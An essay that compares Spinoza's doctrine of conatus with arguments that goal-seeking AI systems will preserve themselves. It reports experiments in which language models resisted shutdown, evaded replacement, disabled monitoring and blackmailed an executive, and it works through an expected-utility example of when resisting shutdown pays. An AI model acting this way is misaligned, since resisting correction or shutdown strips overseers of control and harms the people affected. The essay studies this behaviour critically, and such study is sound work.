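# Spinoza's conatus and the self-preservation of AI systems

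## What Spinoza claims and how he argues for it

The Dutch philosopher Baruch Spinoza (1632–1677) held that each thing strives to persevere in its being. He called this striving conatus, Latin for striving or endeavour. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that capable goal-seeking machines will tend to protect themselves, because they cannot reach their goals if they are switched off. How much Spinoza's doctrine supports Omohundro's prediction depends first on what Spinoza meant and whether his proof works, and philosophers still disagree about both.

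Spinoza's *Ethics* (1677) is set out like a geometry textbook. Definitions and axioms come first, then numbered propositions, each with a demonstration that usually cites earlier ones. Some propositions also have scholia, which are notes in looser prose. By convention, "III P6" means the sixth proposition of Part III. In Part I, Spinoza defines a substance as something that exists in itself and that one can conceive without conceiving anything else. He argues that there is only one substance, which he calls God or Nature. Everything else is a mode of this substance, a particular way in which it exists. Martin Lin (2004) writes in *Spinoza's Metaphysics of Desire* that finite things relate to God roughly as a baseball's momentum relates to the baseball. Spinoza calls finite modes, such as a stone, an animal or a mind, singular things. The essence of a thing is that which, when given, makes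 the thing exist and, when removed, removes the thing.

Valtteri Viljanen's *Theory of Conatus* describes precedents for Spinoza's idea. The Stoics built an ethics on the impulse to self-preservation, Descartes made it a law of nature that each thing, insofar as it is in itself, continues in the same state, and Hobbes used "endeavour" for the small beginnings of motion. According to Rodolfo Garau's *Conatus*, the term derives from a concept that late-scholastic writers used on and off.

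### What Proposition 6 means

In Edwin Curley's translation, which Viljanen slightly modifies, III P6 reads: "Each thing, insofar as it is in itself, strives to persevere in its being." The older translation by R. H. M. Elwes has "endeavours to persist".

III P6 depends heavily on its qualifying phrase, *quantum in se est* ("insofar as it is in itself"). Lin adopts an analysis by Michael Della Rocca, who found a technical meaning for the phrase in Descartes: a thing does something "insofar as it is in itself" if and only if its state is such that it will do so unless external causes prevent it. A falling stone that kills a healthy man is therefore not a counterexample to III P6, because the stone is an external cause. An objector has to find a thing that fails to strive to preserve itself, or that strives to destroy itself, when nothing outside it explains the failure.

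Striving also does not require a mind. In an earlier book on Descartes's physics, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Spinoza's Psychological Theory* (2001), Spinoza explained that by a striving for motion he meant only that a part of matter would go somewhere if no cause stopped it, not that it had any thought.

Lin distinguishes two easily confused formulas that differ in how strong they make the claim. In both, *x* is a singular thing and *A* is an action.

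1. If *x* does *A*, then *A* helps *x*.
2. *x* does *A*, insofar as *x* can, if and only if *A* helps *x*.

Suppose a deer stands in a burning wood and running would save it. We can't infer from Formula 1 whether the deer runs, because the formula only rules out harmful actions, and a deer that did nothing would satisfy it. Formula 2 entails that the deer runs if it can. Only Formula 2 lets us infer what a thing will do from what would benefit it, and Spinoza reasons that way throughout Part III, as when he concludes that people strive to destroy whatever they believe harms them. Lin therefore takes III P6 to assert Formula 2, which a successful proof must establish.

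### The demonstration

The proof is a few lines long. Spelled out with the propositions that Spinoza cites, it runs as follows.

1. Singular things are modes that express God's attributes in a fixed and definite way (I P25, corollary).
2. God's power is identical with God's essence (I P34), so singular things express the power by which God exists and acts.
3. No thing contains anything that could destroy it (III P4).
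4. A thing is opposed to everything that could take away its existence (III P5).
5. Therefore each thing, as far as it can and as far as it is in itself, strives to persevere in its being (III P6).

Steps 1 and 2 depend on the metaphysics of Part I. Spinoza identifies God's essence with God's power because everything, God included, follows from that essence alone. He never defines "express", and a reader who accepts that Nature as a whole is powerful might still doubt that each finite part of it is. Viljanen suggests that an expression, for Spinoza, keeps the basic character of what it expresses, so an expression of something essentially powerful has power too. That is reasonable within Spinoza's system, but someone who rejects the doctrine of one substance has no reason to grant it.

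Spinoza calls III P4 self-evident: "Nothing can be destroyed, except by a cause external to itself." He argues that the definition of a thing affirms its essence and never denies it, so anyone who considers only the thing itself will find nothing in it that could destroy it. An obvious objection is that all human beings necessarily die, so mortality seems to be part of the human essence. Lin replies that Spinoza does not count every necessary feature of a thing as part of its essence. The essence gives the necessary and sufficient conditions for the thing to exist, and meeting those conditions can hardly imply that it does not exist.

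Viljanen reports a harder objection from Della Rocca in *On the Derivation and Meaning of Spinoza's Conatus Doctrine*. The appeal to definitions shows at most that no thing's essence suffices to destroy it. Della Rocca argues that to get from there to III P6, Spinoza relies on a different claim, that no *state* of a thing suffices to destroy it. For example, a man's current state may include a lethal tumour even though nothing in his essence is lethal. Viljanen himself takes "the thing itself" to mean the thing as its essence alone would constitute it, so the tumour counts as an external cause even though it is inside the body. This reading rescues III P4, but it uses "external" in a sense that readers wouldn't expect.

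### Candles, time bombs and suicide

Lin responds to two apparent cases of self-destruction, a lit candle that burns itself out and a time bomb that blows itself up. Candles, he points out, do not light themselves, so the burning has a cause outside the candle. The bomb carries its own trigger, but he denies that it is a genuine individual. A real definition gives only the conditions for a thing's existence, whereas a definition of a bomb set for noon would have to entail that the bomb exists before noon and does not exist afterwards. The bomb is therefore a set of parts that never make up an integrated whole.

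The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a drawback of this answer. It makes III P4 a test of what counts as a thing, and the proposition's plausibility then depends on whether there is a basic metaphysical difference between objects that tend to destroy themselves and objects that do not. The answer also risks circularity, because if self-destruction is enough to disqualify something from being a thing, no observation could count against III P4.

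Harm that people do to themselves because of false beliefs is easier to explain. A man might drink wine without knowing that someone has poisoned it. On Lin's account, the act comes partly from his striving, because wine is good for him, and partly from an external cause, because his mistaken idea of the glass originates outside his mind. The stronger a thing's own power is relative to the outside influence, the better its behaviour preserves it. The conatus still operates when outside causes interfere, as they nearly always do.

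Suicide is the hard case, and Spinoza takes it up himself in the scholium to IV P20. No one, he writes, kills himself from the necessity of his own nature. He describes three ways in which it can happen under compulsion:

- Another person twists the man's hand, which happens to hold a sword, and turns the blade against his heart.
- A tyrant orders him to open his veins, as happened to Seneca, and he accepts a lesser evil to escape a greater one.
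- Hidden external causes so disorder his imagination and affect his body that the body takes on a nature contrary to the one it had.

Lin remarks that the man with the sword does not commit suicide. Seneca's case counts against the doctrine, because if people want only to preserve themselves, he should have preferred a painful execution the next morning to a painless death that night, since he would have lived a few hours longer. Jonathan Bennett, whose 1984 study of the *Ethics* Lin cites, objected that the disordered imagination explains nothing, because if illness turns a man into someone else who then kills himself, that new person has still committed suicide. Lin proposes a repair in which the illness breaks the man into parts that destroy one another, so that no single individual remains to be the suicide. This repeats the time-bomb answer and raises the same worry about circularity.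 Lin concedes that coerced suicide remains an anomaly, but adds that one anomaly is rarely enough to refute a theory.

### From not destroying oneself to striving

Even if we grant III P4 with "external" in its stretched sense, step 4 also needs opposition, which III P5 is supposed to supply. Spinoza argues that things that can destroy each other cannot exist in the same subject, because the subject would then contain something able to destroy it. But things may be able to destroy each other without being able to destroy the subject that contains them. A human body, for example, contains cells that kill other cells, and it lives on. Lin raises this difficulty and reports Don Garrett's solution, which is that whatever is truly *in* a thing follows from the thing's essence, so anything that destroyed what is in the thing would have to attack that essence too.

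Even with that repair, a larger gap remains. Bennett called the argument "glaringly fallacious". As Viljanen explains the charge, III P5 establishes at best that a thing is *unlike* anything that would destroy it, while III P6 requires that the thing *exert itself against* such things. Daniel Garber similarly argues that III P4 and III P5 show only that a thing goes on existing until something external destroys it, and it might not resist at all. Lin's example is a thing that crumbles to dust the moment anything external touches it, which the two propositions don't exclude. In a letter of 1699, Leibniz had already distinguished keeping a state until something changes it, which even an indifferent thing does, from having a force that resists the change.

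III P4 and III P5 leave more than active resistance unproved. A thing that never acts against itself might do only neutral things, which neither help nor harm its chances. It might strive for something else altogether, a possibility that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a continuing challenge for sympathetic readers. Or it might fail to save itself when it could. Curley tried to close the gap by arguing that if a thing, left alone, did what would not maintain it, it would be doing something that destroys it. According to Viljanen, Garrett replies that failing to maintain oneself is different from destroying oneself. Garrett seems plainly right. The two propositions alone do not entail even Lin's weaker formula, let alone the one that predicts behaviour.

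### The replies from power

These critics all assume that steps 3 and 4 contain the actual argument. Bennett said explicitly that the opening lines about God's power are only introductory, whereas Spinoza's defenders start from those lines.

Lin finds a second argument in them. For Spinoza, God causes all things in the same sense in which he causes himself, and a singular thing is God's power in a finite form. That power issues in action, sustains God's own existence, and produces everything it can, since everything in Spinoza's universe is necessary. If a finite thing has the same power, limited only from outside, then it too acts, acts to sustain itself, and does everything it can to that end, which is what the second formula says.

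Lin uses a definition to explain why a finite thing's share of divine power sustains that thing rather than God or its neighbour. Something, *x*, is the cause of itself if and only if *x* has the power to bring about the existence of *y*, and *x* is identical with *y*. The version for finite things adds "subject to limitations imposed by external causes". Lin says this phrase must qualify the power, because power comes in degrees and identity does not. A finite thing cannot bring itself into existence, but it can, within limits, bring about its *continued* existence. Lin also responds to the suspicion that finite power might preserve a thing only some of the time. He argues that, for Spinoza, to be finite is to be open to limitation by external causes of the same kind, and any other defect would need a source that Spinoza's system does not contain. Lin adds that Spinoza's first readers would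 have recognised this pattern of argument, since Thomas Aquinas had derived the desire of all creatures to exist from their likeness to God.

Garrett also defends the proof, but with a different argument. As Lin describes it, a thing is like a substance to the degree that it is "in itself", and so it helps to cause and explain its own continuation. The doctrine then follows from what Spinoza says in Part I about being in something and being caused by it, and III P4 and III P5 mainly show *how* it is true. Lin objects that Garrett never shows why a singular thing should be in itself to any degree.

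Viljanen thinks that the text contains a single argument that needs every part. Having power does not rule out a thing using that power against itself, so Spinoza needs III P4 to rule it out. III P5 adds that each thing has a definition from which a consistent set of properties follows. But the opposition in III P5 is logical, like that between two properties that no triangle could have at once, while III P6 is about real opposition, like that between two forces pushing one body in contrary directions. The claim that singular things have power turns logical opposition into real opposition, given how the seventeenth century understood power. Collisions were seen as contests, and a force that gave way at the first obstacle would hardly have counted as a force. Viljanen admits that Spinoza wrote carelessly in presenting real opposition as following from III P5 alone.

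Lin and Viljanen make a good case that the proof is much better than Bennett allowed. Their defense depends on the claim that each finite thing is a portion of the power of a self-causing God. A defender of III P6 who leaves that claim out still has to close the gap that Garber described.

### Essence, time and desire

Spinoza further concludes in III P7 that the striving is "nothing else but the actual essence of the thing in question". He reasons that effects follow necessarily from any essence and that a thing has no power beyond what follows from its nature, so its power and its essence are the same. He cites III P6 to get from power in general to the power of persevering, so any flaw in III P6 also weakens III P7. If III P7 holds, a thing could not give up striving to preserve itself and remain the same thing. Spinoza adds in IV P25 that no one preserves his being for the sake of anything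 else.

In III P8, Spinoza adds that the striving has no fixed time limit. If a thing's own power determined when it would end, the thing would destroy itself at that time, contrary to III P4. The time bomb is again an apparent counterexample, and the only reply is again that it is not really one thing.

In III P9 Spinoza applies this to the mind, which strives to persevere whether its ideas are clear or confused, and is conscious of doing so. The scholium calls this striving will when it is related to the mind alone and appetite when it is related to mind and body together. Desire is appetite with consciousness of it. Spinoza then reverses the usual order of explanation by claiming that "we deem a thing to be good, because we strive for it", and not that we strive for it because we judge it good.

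Striving is harder to define for a mind than for a body, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticizes III P6 for leaving the question open. Justin Steinberg's *The Affirmative Mind* (2023) proposes that a mind's striving consists entirely in its ideas affirming that their objects exist. That would reconcile the scholium with Part II, where Spinoza treats the will as affirming and denying, without mentioning self-preservation.

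### Inertia, purpose or power

Commentators have understood III P6 in three quite different ways, and they lead to different expectations about a thing under threat.

If the conatus is a principle of inertia, a thing stays as it is until something external changes it. The vocabulary supports this reading, since both *conatus* and *quantum in se est* occur in Descartes's physics. As Viljanen notes in the lexicon entry *Striving*, Spinoza still wrote in the *Theological-Political Treatise* of 1670 that each thing strives to persevere in its "state". The inertial reading also brings III P6 close to what III P4 can prove. But it suits people less well than stones, because Spinoza goes on to derive from III P6 that the mind strives to imagine whatever increases the body's power of acting (III P12), and a body coasting in a straight line does nothing to speed itself up.

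On another reading, the striving is goal-directed, so a thing does what it does *because* doing so will keep it in existence. Viljanen names a 1999 paper by Garrett as the classic defence of this reading. It fits human conduct well, and Spinoza writes that people do everything for an end, their own advantage. They need not be conscious of that end. Spinoza describes greedy men who think only of money, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy infers that confused people may consciously pursue things other than their own preservation. But Spinoza also insists that nature has no goals and that what people call a final cause is only a human desire, which counts against the reading. As a compromise, Viljanen proposes that one may explain an action by its likely result, provided one remembers that the agent's essence determines which results it strives for.

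On the third reading, which Lin and Viljanen share in outline, conatus is the expression of power. A thing produces whatever follows from its essence, much as properties follow from the definition of a triangle, and pushes against whatever hinders it. According to *Striving*, this approach has more or less replaced the older one that derived everything from III P4 and III P5. It has the best claim to be what Spinoza meant, because it gives the opening of the demonstration a role in the argument and explains III P12. But Viljanen's version also weakens the link between persevering in one's being and staying alive. He treats the change from "state" to "being" as significant, and concludes that a thing strives to do what follows from its own nature, which includes continuing to exist but is not limited to it. His example is IV P72, where Spinoza holds that a free man always acts honestly, even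 when treachery would save his life.

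## Why a goal-seeking machine might preserve itself

Omohundro starts from a machine that has a goal and treats the machine's survival as a means to that goal. His argument does not depend on a theory of what things essentially are.

### Omohundro's chess robot

*The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain drives, meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, illustrates the argument with a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The argument runs roughly as follows.

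1. An intelligent system takes whatever actions are most likely to accomplish its goal. It doesn't matter what the goal is, or whether the system is a neural network or something else.
2. A powerful system that can improve itself will come closer and closer to maximising expected utility.
3. A chess robot plays no more chess once somebody turns it off or destroys it, so both outcomes have very low utility for the robot.
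4. The robot can predict that somebody may turn it off, and it can do something about it.
5. Therefore the robot will try to stay on, unless something in its design counteracts the tendency.

A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how desirable it is. The expected utility of an action is the sum of those numbers, each multiplied by the probability that the action leads to that outcome. Omohundro thinks powerful systems will maximise expected utility because a system with inconsistent preferences wastes resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, and other people can take money from him on each trip. Markets and evolution remove only the inconsistencies that a competitor is already exploiting, but a machine that examines its own design would have a reason to remove them all.

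Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, assumes that agents maximise expected utility but is sceptical of the argument that optimisation must produce such agents. I don't think self-protection depends on that argument, though.

A robot with slightly inconsistent preferences would still have a reason to stay switched on, as long as it usually picks actions that lead to more chess.

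The phrase "unless explicitly counteracted" limits the prediction considerably. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) imagined the chess robot killing a roboticist who keeps trying to unplug it. He attributed this to a utility function that gives no negative weight to murder, and proposed building systems with cooperative goals and subjecting them to laws and enforcement. A machine that accepts shutdown because its developers trained it to do so therefore doesn't contradict his thesis.

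### Bostrom and goal preservation

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis. As he stated it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the thesis holds that some instrumental goals raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological tug. He pointed out that most people have an instrumental reason to file a tax return, but nobody would call that a drive.

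Bostrom's case for self-preservation is more guarded than Omohundro's. If an agent's final goal extends into the future, then in many scenarios the agent could advance that goal by surviving to act on it, which gives it an instrumental reason to survive. Humans often also value survival for its own sake, but a designer could build an artificial agent that does not. Such an agent would still care about its survival instrumentally, "to some degree" and under a fairly wide range of conditions.

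Bostrom considered goal preservation more fundamental than survival. An agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if its future self still has them, so it has a reason to prevent them from changing. Survival matters less to software, which can move to new hardware or make exact copies of itself. If a copy with the same goals carries on, the original may lose nothing it cares about. Omohundro took a partly different view. He expected systems with copies to keep protecting themselves, because each would be more certain of its own commitment to its goals than of anyone else's. That reason is weaker when the other system is an exact copy than when it is a stranger.

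Goal preservation has exceptions too. Bostrom noted that an agent might adopt a new final goal of keeping its promises, so that others would trust it enough to make a deal. Omohundro added that a defeated military system would rather accept changes that keep some of its original goals than be destroyed. Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require goal preservation at all.

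### A worked example

Suppose a machine's only goal is to see a task finished, which is worth 10 units of utility. The machine finishes the task with probability 0.9 if it stays on, and someone else finishes it with probability 0.2 if the machine is off. Resisting shutdown lowers utility by 1 unit and works half the time.

- Accepting shutdown is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2.
- Resisting is worth 0.5 × (0.9 × 10) + 0.5 × (0.2 × 10) − 1 = 4.5.

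The machine does better by resisting, even though the calculation assigns no value to its survival. Now suppose a successor would finish the task with probability 0.95.

- Accepting shutdown is worth 0.95 × 10 = 9.5.
- Resisting is worth 0.5 × (0.9 × 10) + 0.5 × (0.95 × 10) − 1 = 8.25.

The machine no longer has a motive to resist. Even if resistance carried no penalty, it would be worth only 9.25, because it would keep a better worker from doing the job.

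Let *V* be the value of the task, *q* the chance that resistance works, and *c* the value lost in the attempt. Let *p* be the probability of success if the machine stays on, and *r* the probability if it is shut down. In general, resisting is worthwhile when *qV*(*p* − *r*) > *c*. With the numbers above, *p* must exceed *r* by more than 0.2. The machine would therefore do better to accept shutdown if its successor had a 0.75 chance of success, even though the successor would be worse at the task.

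Designers can also change the result by changing what the machine values. In the original case, a further penalty of more than 2.5 units for resisting would make acceptance the better choice. Adding such a penalty counteracts the drive in the simplest model, but instilling one reliably in a real system is much harder.

### Do most goals favour survival?

The example shows how one goal can give a machine a motive to preserve itself. Bostrom's thesis covers a wide range of goals, and several authors have tried to prove or refute something like it mathematically.

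*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves that in many environments where shutdown is possible, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open, which tends to mean avoiding shutdown. The proof applies to an agent that already behaves optimally in a Markov decision process (a model in which an agent moves between states and collects rewards) with certain symmetries. "Most" refers to the possible ways of redistributing rewards among the states.

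Real AI systems are trained, and their behaviour need not be optimal for any reward function. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes Turner's own argument that trained policies do not optimise reward, which is a reason for caution in applying his theorem to them. It also cites a later formal argument by Krakovna and Kramar that an agent that learns a goal compatible with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation.

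The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow reached a less favourable result in *Instrumental Divergence*. He imagines a superintelligent agent whose desires we know nothing about. He represents its desires as a number for each way the world could turn out, and draws the numbers at random under three conditions: each world has the same expected value, the distribution is symmetric around that value, and knowing how much the agent values one world doesn't help us predict how much it values another.

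For any two acts *A* and *B*, the difference between their expected utilities is the sum, over all worlds, of each world's value times the difference between its probability under *A* and under *B*. Those differences in probability add up to zero, so the expected advantage of *A* over *B* is also zero. Since the distribution is symmetric, the agent is as likely to prefer *A* to *B* as *B* to *A*, including when *A* protects the agent's life and *B* ends it. Gallow concludes that, if we know nothing about an agent's desires, we should not think it more likely than not to promote its own survival.

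Critics object that this model covers only a single choice between two acts, so it leaves out actions that put an agent in a better position for later choices. Convergence is supposed to arise from those actions. Gallow extends the result to sequences of choices, but the extension compares complete plans, whereas the thesis concerns the first step that the best plans have in common.

Suppose that shutdown leads to one outcome and staying on lets the agent choose among nine others, all of them certain. If the agent values the ten outcomes at random, it prefers shutdown to any *particular* alternative half the time. But shutdown is the best of all ten only one time in ten, so nine times in ten the agent has a reason to stay on. The second comparison, with all the alternatives at once, is much closer to what Bostrom meant.

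Gallow accepts part of this. He finds biases towards choices that allow more choices later, towards preserving desires, and towards leaving less to chance. He denies that the first amounts to a bias towards survival. In his example, an agent can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. More of the available plans begin with roulette, so an agent with random desires is more likely to play. But the example depends on a game in which the dangerous choice leaves more options open than the safe one, whereas ordinarily an agent keeps more options open by avoiding shutdown. A more serious difficulty is the assumption that an agent's values for different worlds are independent, since an agent that likes a world with a thousand paperclips probably also likes one with a thousand and one.

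Tarsney partly defends the self-preservation claim with a different argument. A destroyed agent can have no further effect, so only one probability distribution over outcomes remains open to it. A surviving agent could usually get the same distribution by doing nothing, and it also has other options. A randomly generated agent is therefore more likely to choose survival. Tarsney acknowledges that one real option rarely includes everything another offers, because most choices give up some possibilities to gain others. In the worked example, if the successor starts work only after the shutdown, a machine that stays on and does nothing would not get the outcome that shutdown brings.

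Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that writers often run together:

- Certain things, such as power, would help agents to achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of agents are likely to pursue those things.
- They are likely to pursue them to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

Thorstad observes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He argues that none of the leading defences establishes the claim about disempowerment that arguments for existential catastrophe depend on.

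Much of this criticism doesn't affect the prediction about self-preservation, because a machine might resist shutdown without seeking anything so drastic. But two of Thorstad's objections to Turner's theorem apply directly to shutdown. One is that the theorem counts rearrangements of an agent's values, while an agent acts on the values it has. An agent that values being off more than anything else will shut itself down, however many rearrangements would have made it stay on. To predict behaviour, we need to know which values training is likely to produce.

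The other objection is about how the model represents shutdown. Thorstad replaces the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. A sophisticated agent might well treat all those states as practically the same, but then the number of states is also a poor guide to how it will respond to ordinary shutdown. These objections seem right, and they limit the theorem to a result about a space of possible goals. They do not affect the simpler point that a machine with an unfinished task and no adequate successor has some reason to stay on.

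### Experiments on language models

Researchers have tested whether language models resist shutdown or replacement, mostly in scenarios designed to provoke resistance. The results bear on whether a model preserves itself as a means or as an end. If survival is only a means, resistance should depend on the model's task and stop when shutdown no longer threatens that task, whereas a model that valued survival as an end would still resist.

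Apollo Research's tests of OpenAI's o1 model, published in December 2024, favour the first explanation. Chin (2026) recounts in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* that the researchers gave o1 a strong goal and let it find messages indicating that the company would soon replace it. The model tried to avoid replacement in about 2 per cent of tests and to disable its monitoring in about 5 per cent. Without the strong instruction to pursue the goal, it tried to disable its monitoring in less than 1 per cent. Apollo described these as tests of what the model could do, and did not claim to have measured how it normally behaves.

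Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* study of June 2025 is harder to interpret. It placed 16 models from several companies in a simulated corporate email system and gave each an ordinary business goal. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to shut it down that day and that the executive had a damaging secret. Several models, including Claude Opus 4, resorted to blackmail. Chin reports that most of the models resorted to blackmail, corporate espionage or something similar when the researchers removed less harmful options, and that explicitly telling them not to reduced this behavior but did not eliminate it. Shutdown would have ended both the model's operation and its work on the goal, so the blackmail is compatible with either explanation.

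Palisade Research, an independent lab, ran a plainer test in 2025. Its researchers gave models a series of mathematics problems and warned them that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The results varied greatly with the wording and the model:

| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| No instruction to allow shutdown | OpenAI's o3 interfered in 79 of 100 runs |
| Explicit instruction to allow shutdown | o3 interfered in 7 of 100 runs |
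| Stronger instruction that shutdown overrides everything else | Grok 4 interfered in about 90 per cent of runs |

Claude and Gemini models complied almost every time in the initial trials. The fall from 79 to 7 suggests that o3 often resisted because it had not been told whether finishing the problems or allowing shutdown came first. That does not explain Grok 4's resistance, because it had been told clearly which came first.

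Palisade also found that models resisted more when told they would never run again, and called this "survival behaviour". This is the best evidence in these experiments for survival as an end, because permanent shutdown disrupts work on the current set of problems no more than temporary shutdown does. It isn't conclusive, because a model might care about tasks beyond the current one, or the dramatic wording might prompt it to imitate stories about machines that fear death.

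Palisade's researchers also suggested that training could lead models to resist shutdown without any plan or wish to survive. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding rewards models mainly for correct final answers, so it may teach them to get around obstacles, including shutdown. This explanation fits the large differences between companies' models well, since the companies train them differently. In December 2025 the lab also found some resistance to shutdown in a robot, and explicit instructions again reduced it but did not remove it.

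*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies and rated the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible", meaning that some evidence supports it but has serious limitations. The review did not estimate the probability of self-preservation. The studies were few or confined to narrow settings, and none of the 19 gave strong grounds for expecting the same behaviour in ordinary use. The review covers models available up to mid-2025, so it provides little evidence about current ones.

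In Anthropic's experiment, Claude was much more likely to attempt blackmail when, in its reasoning, it treated the scenario as real than when it treated it as a test. A low rate of resistance may therefore partly reflect that a model recognizes it is being tested.

Training can lower the rates. In *Teaching Claude Why*, published in May 2026, Anthropic reported that training on examples of AI safety principles and fictional stories about well-behaved AI cut the blackmail rate in its test from 65 to 19 per cent. According to Chin, more recent Claude models score at or near zero on the original test. Training may have counteracted the drive, as Omohundro's qualification allows, or the drive may have been weak to begin with. Chin warns that the same motive will reappear in other forms, and cites later tests in which models tampered with code or helped a user commit fraud. But helping with fraud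 protects neither the model nor its goal, so it is weak evidence that a motive for self-preservation persists.

The content of the training matters as well as the amount. In *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) fine-tuned models on different sets of written principles. One set drew on Aristotle's account of virtue and encouraged autonomy and a sense of self-worth, while another taught subordination to human authority. The more models were trained on the virtue principles, the more they endorsed and displayed behaviour such as standing their ground and seeking freedom from monitoring. Models trained on subordination did so least, but they were also the most willing to help users with harmful requests.

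## How writers have linked conatus with AI

Few writers have compared Spinoza's conatus with the behaviour of AI systems, and most have done so briefly. Neither Omohundro's argument nor Bostrom's uses Spinoza's doctrine. Chin traces Omohundro's reasoning to microeconomics, and the LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* names John von Neumann's economic theory as support for it. Scholars who bring Spinoza into writing about AI have mostly addressed other questions.

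In *AI and Spinoza*, the legal scholar De Lucia Dahlbeck (2020) studies the international negotiations over autonomous weapons and criticizes how negotiators picture machine intelligence. She argues that Spinoza would have thought it a mistake to call any AI system completely autonomous, because he held that every finite thing depends partly on outside causes. She describes the power to persevere in being as the essence of every finite thing, but she uses the idea to explain why people benefit from clear thinking.

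The most direct comparison is in a self-published paper, *Modes, Recognition, and Autonomy* (2026), by Modus, Threshold and colleagues. They object that AI safety researchers treat self-preservation as a bug called "instrumental convergence", when in Spinoza's system every mode strives to persist. Modus and Threshold are instances of Anthropic's Claude models, and the only human author is Leon Kuunders, an independent researcher. The closest precedent in the paper's survey of earlier work on Spinoza and AI is a 2025 article by Bodde and Burnside, who describe an AI system as a partly individuated mode with "a self-stabilizing drive to persist".

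The objection to safety research is weak. If every finite thing has a conatus, then so does a pocket calculator, which never resists being switched off. Conatus in this universal sense can't explain why OpenAI's o3 often interfered with shutdown in Palisade's tests while Claude models rarely did. A natural striving isn't necessarily harmless either, since Spinoza concluded that people strive to destroy whatever they believe harms them.

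### Conatus as a condition of viability

Yamaki and Churiki (2026), in *Conatus as Viability*, take a more technical approach. Writing in the journal *Cosmos and History*, they treat the *Ethics* as a general theory of systems that maintain themselves, and restate III P6 as an inequality:

E[d*P*/d*t*] ≥ 0

- *P*(*x*, *t*) is the system's viability, a single number for how well it holds together and how able it is to persist, given its state *x* at time *t*.
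- d*P*/d*t* is the rate at which that number changes. A positive rate corresponds to what Spinoza calls joy and a negative rate to sadness.
- E is the expected value, which averages over chance fluctuations during a short period.

According to Yamaki and Churiki, for anything to exist, its capacity to persist must not be expected to decline. They say that a system that fails this condition ceases to exist.

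The inequality seems too strong, because it requires that a system's viability never fall. The idea of viability comes from the mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin, who calls a system viable as long as it stays within a region of acceptable states. Suppose a delivery robot's battery falls from 100 to 30 per cent during each shift and then recharges. The robot never leaves the acceptable region, but if battery charge measures its viability, it violates the inequality for hours every day, and an ageing animal violates it for years. The inequality also lacks Spinoza's qualification "insofar as it is in itself", which makes his doctrine consistent with outside causes weakening a thing.

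Yamaki and Churiki apply the condition to AI, although they never mention Omohundro or instrumental convergence. They describe a learning system that computes its own viability score and changes its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, whenever it expects the score to fall. For a group of agents, they sum the individual scores and add a term for each pair, which is positive if the two agents support each other and negative if they conflict. An artificial agent is "virtuous" if it helps keep the total from falling. Aligning AI with human values would then mean making humans and machines depend on each other to persist, instead of controlling the machines from outside.

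Whether such an agent would resist shutdown depends on how its designers define the score. Yamaki and Churiki let them compute it from survival, structural integrity or goal satisfaction, which can conflict. The machine discussed earlier, whose successor is more likely to finish the task, should accept shutdown if its score measures goal satisfaction. It should resist if the score measures survival, but only because its designers have made survival a final goal. The proposal therefore describes how to build a self-preserving machine, but gives no reason to expect self-preservation from a system that developers trained for something else.

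### Conatus as something machines lack

In *Is artificial consciousness achievable?*, Farisco, Evers and Changeux (2024) use the human brain as a benchmark for attempts to build conscious machines. They compare one of its features, spontaneous activity that continues without any outside stimulus, to Spinoza's conatus and contrast it with artificial systems. They rule out replicating human consciousness in machines for now, but not a profoundly different artificial kind.

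Spinoza attributed conatus even to stones, so he could not have used it to separate brains from machines. The comparison between brains and machines fits the narrower idea that organisms are active without prompting. Even if machines lack that kind of activity, they might still resist shutdown. A language model that is idle until someone gives it a task can protect that task once it has started. Omohundro's argument doesn't require consciousness either.

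Some self-published proposals are more hopeful. In *Spinozist Value Graph*, jeff962 expects that an AI system that had absorbed the *Ethics* would simply strive to understand, and so would have no reason to harm other rational beings. A companion proposal, *Intrinsic Alignment Through Spinozist Metaphysics*, suggests training a model on the *Ethics* to test the idea. Its author doubts, however, that current language models have a conatus, because they have no body to maintain.

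### Self-perpetuation as the only goal

Other writers come close to Spinoza's position without relying on him. In *There is only one goal or drive*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Freestone argues that Omohundro and Bostrom have the relation between task and survival backwards, because self-perpetuation is the final goal, if anything is, and every other goal derives from it. Spinoza similarly held that no one preserves his being for the sake of anything else. But Freestone mentions Spinoza only in a footnote, which compares living things to "Spinoza's falling stones" to argue that purposes are, strictly speaking, an illusion.

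He begins with a claim he admits is tautological, that whatever fails to perpetuate itself tends to disappear. His example is the bacteria that live in the light organ of the Hawaiian bobtail squid. Their glow hides the squid's silhouette from predators below, and the squid feeds them sugar in return. He says it would be odd to call the bacteria's survival a by-product of their glowing, since the glowing exists because it helped them survive. He expects the same of AI. In his view, a machine told to make paperclips would have to put its own preservation first, or it would never make any.

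Freestone therefore thinks people are safe from rogue AI as long as the tasks they assign have no connection with the machine's own survival and reproduction. Omohundro, by contrast, expects almost any task to create such a connection.

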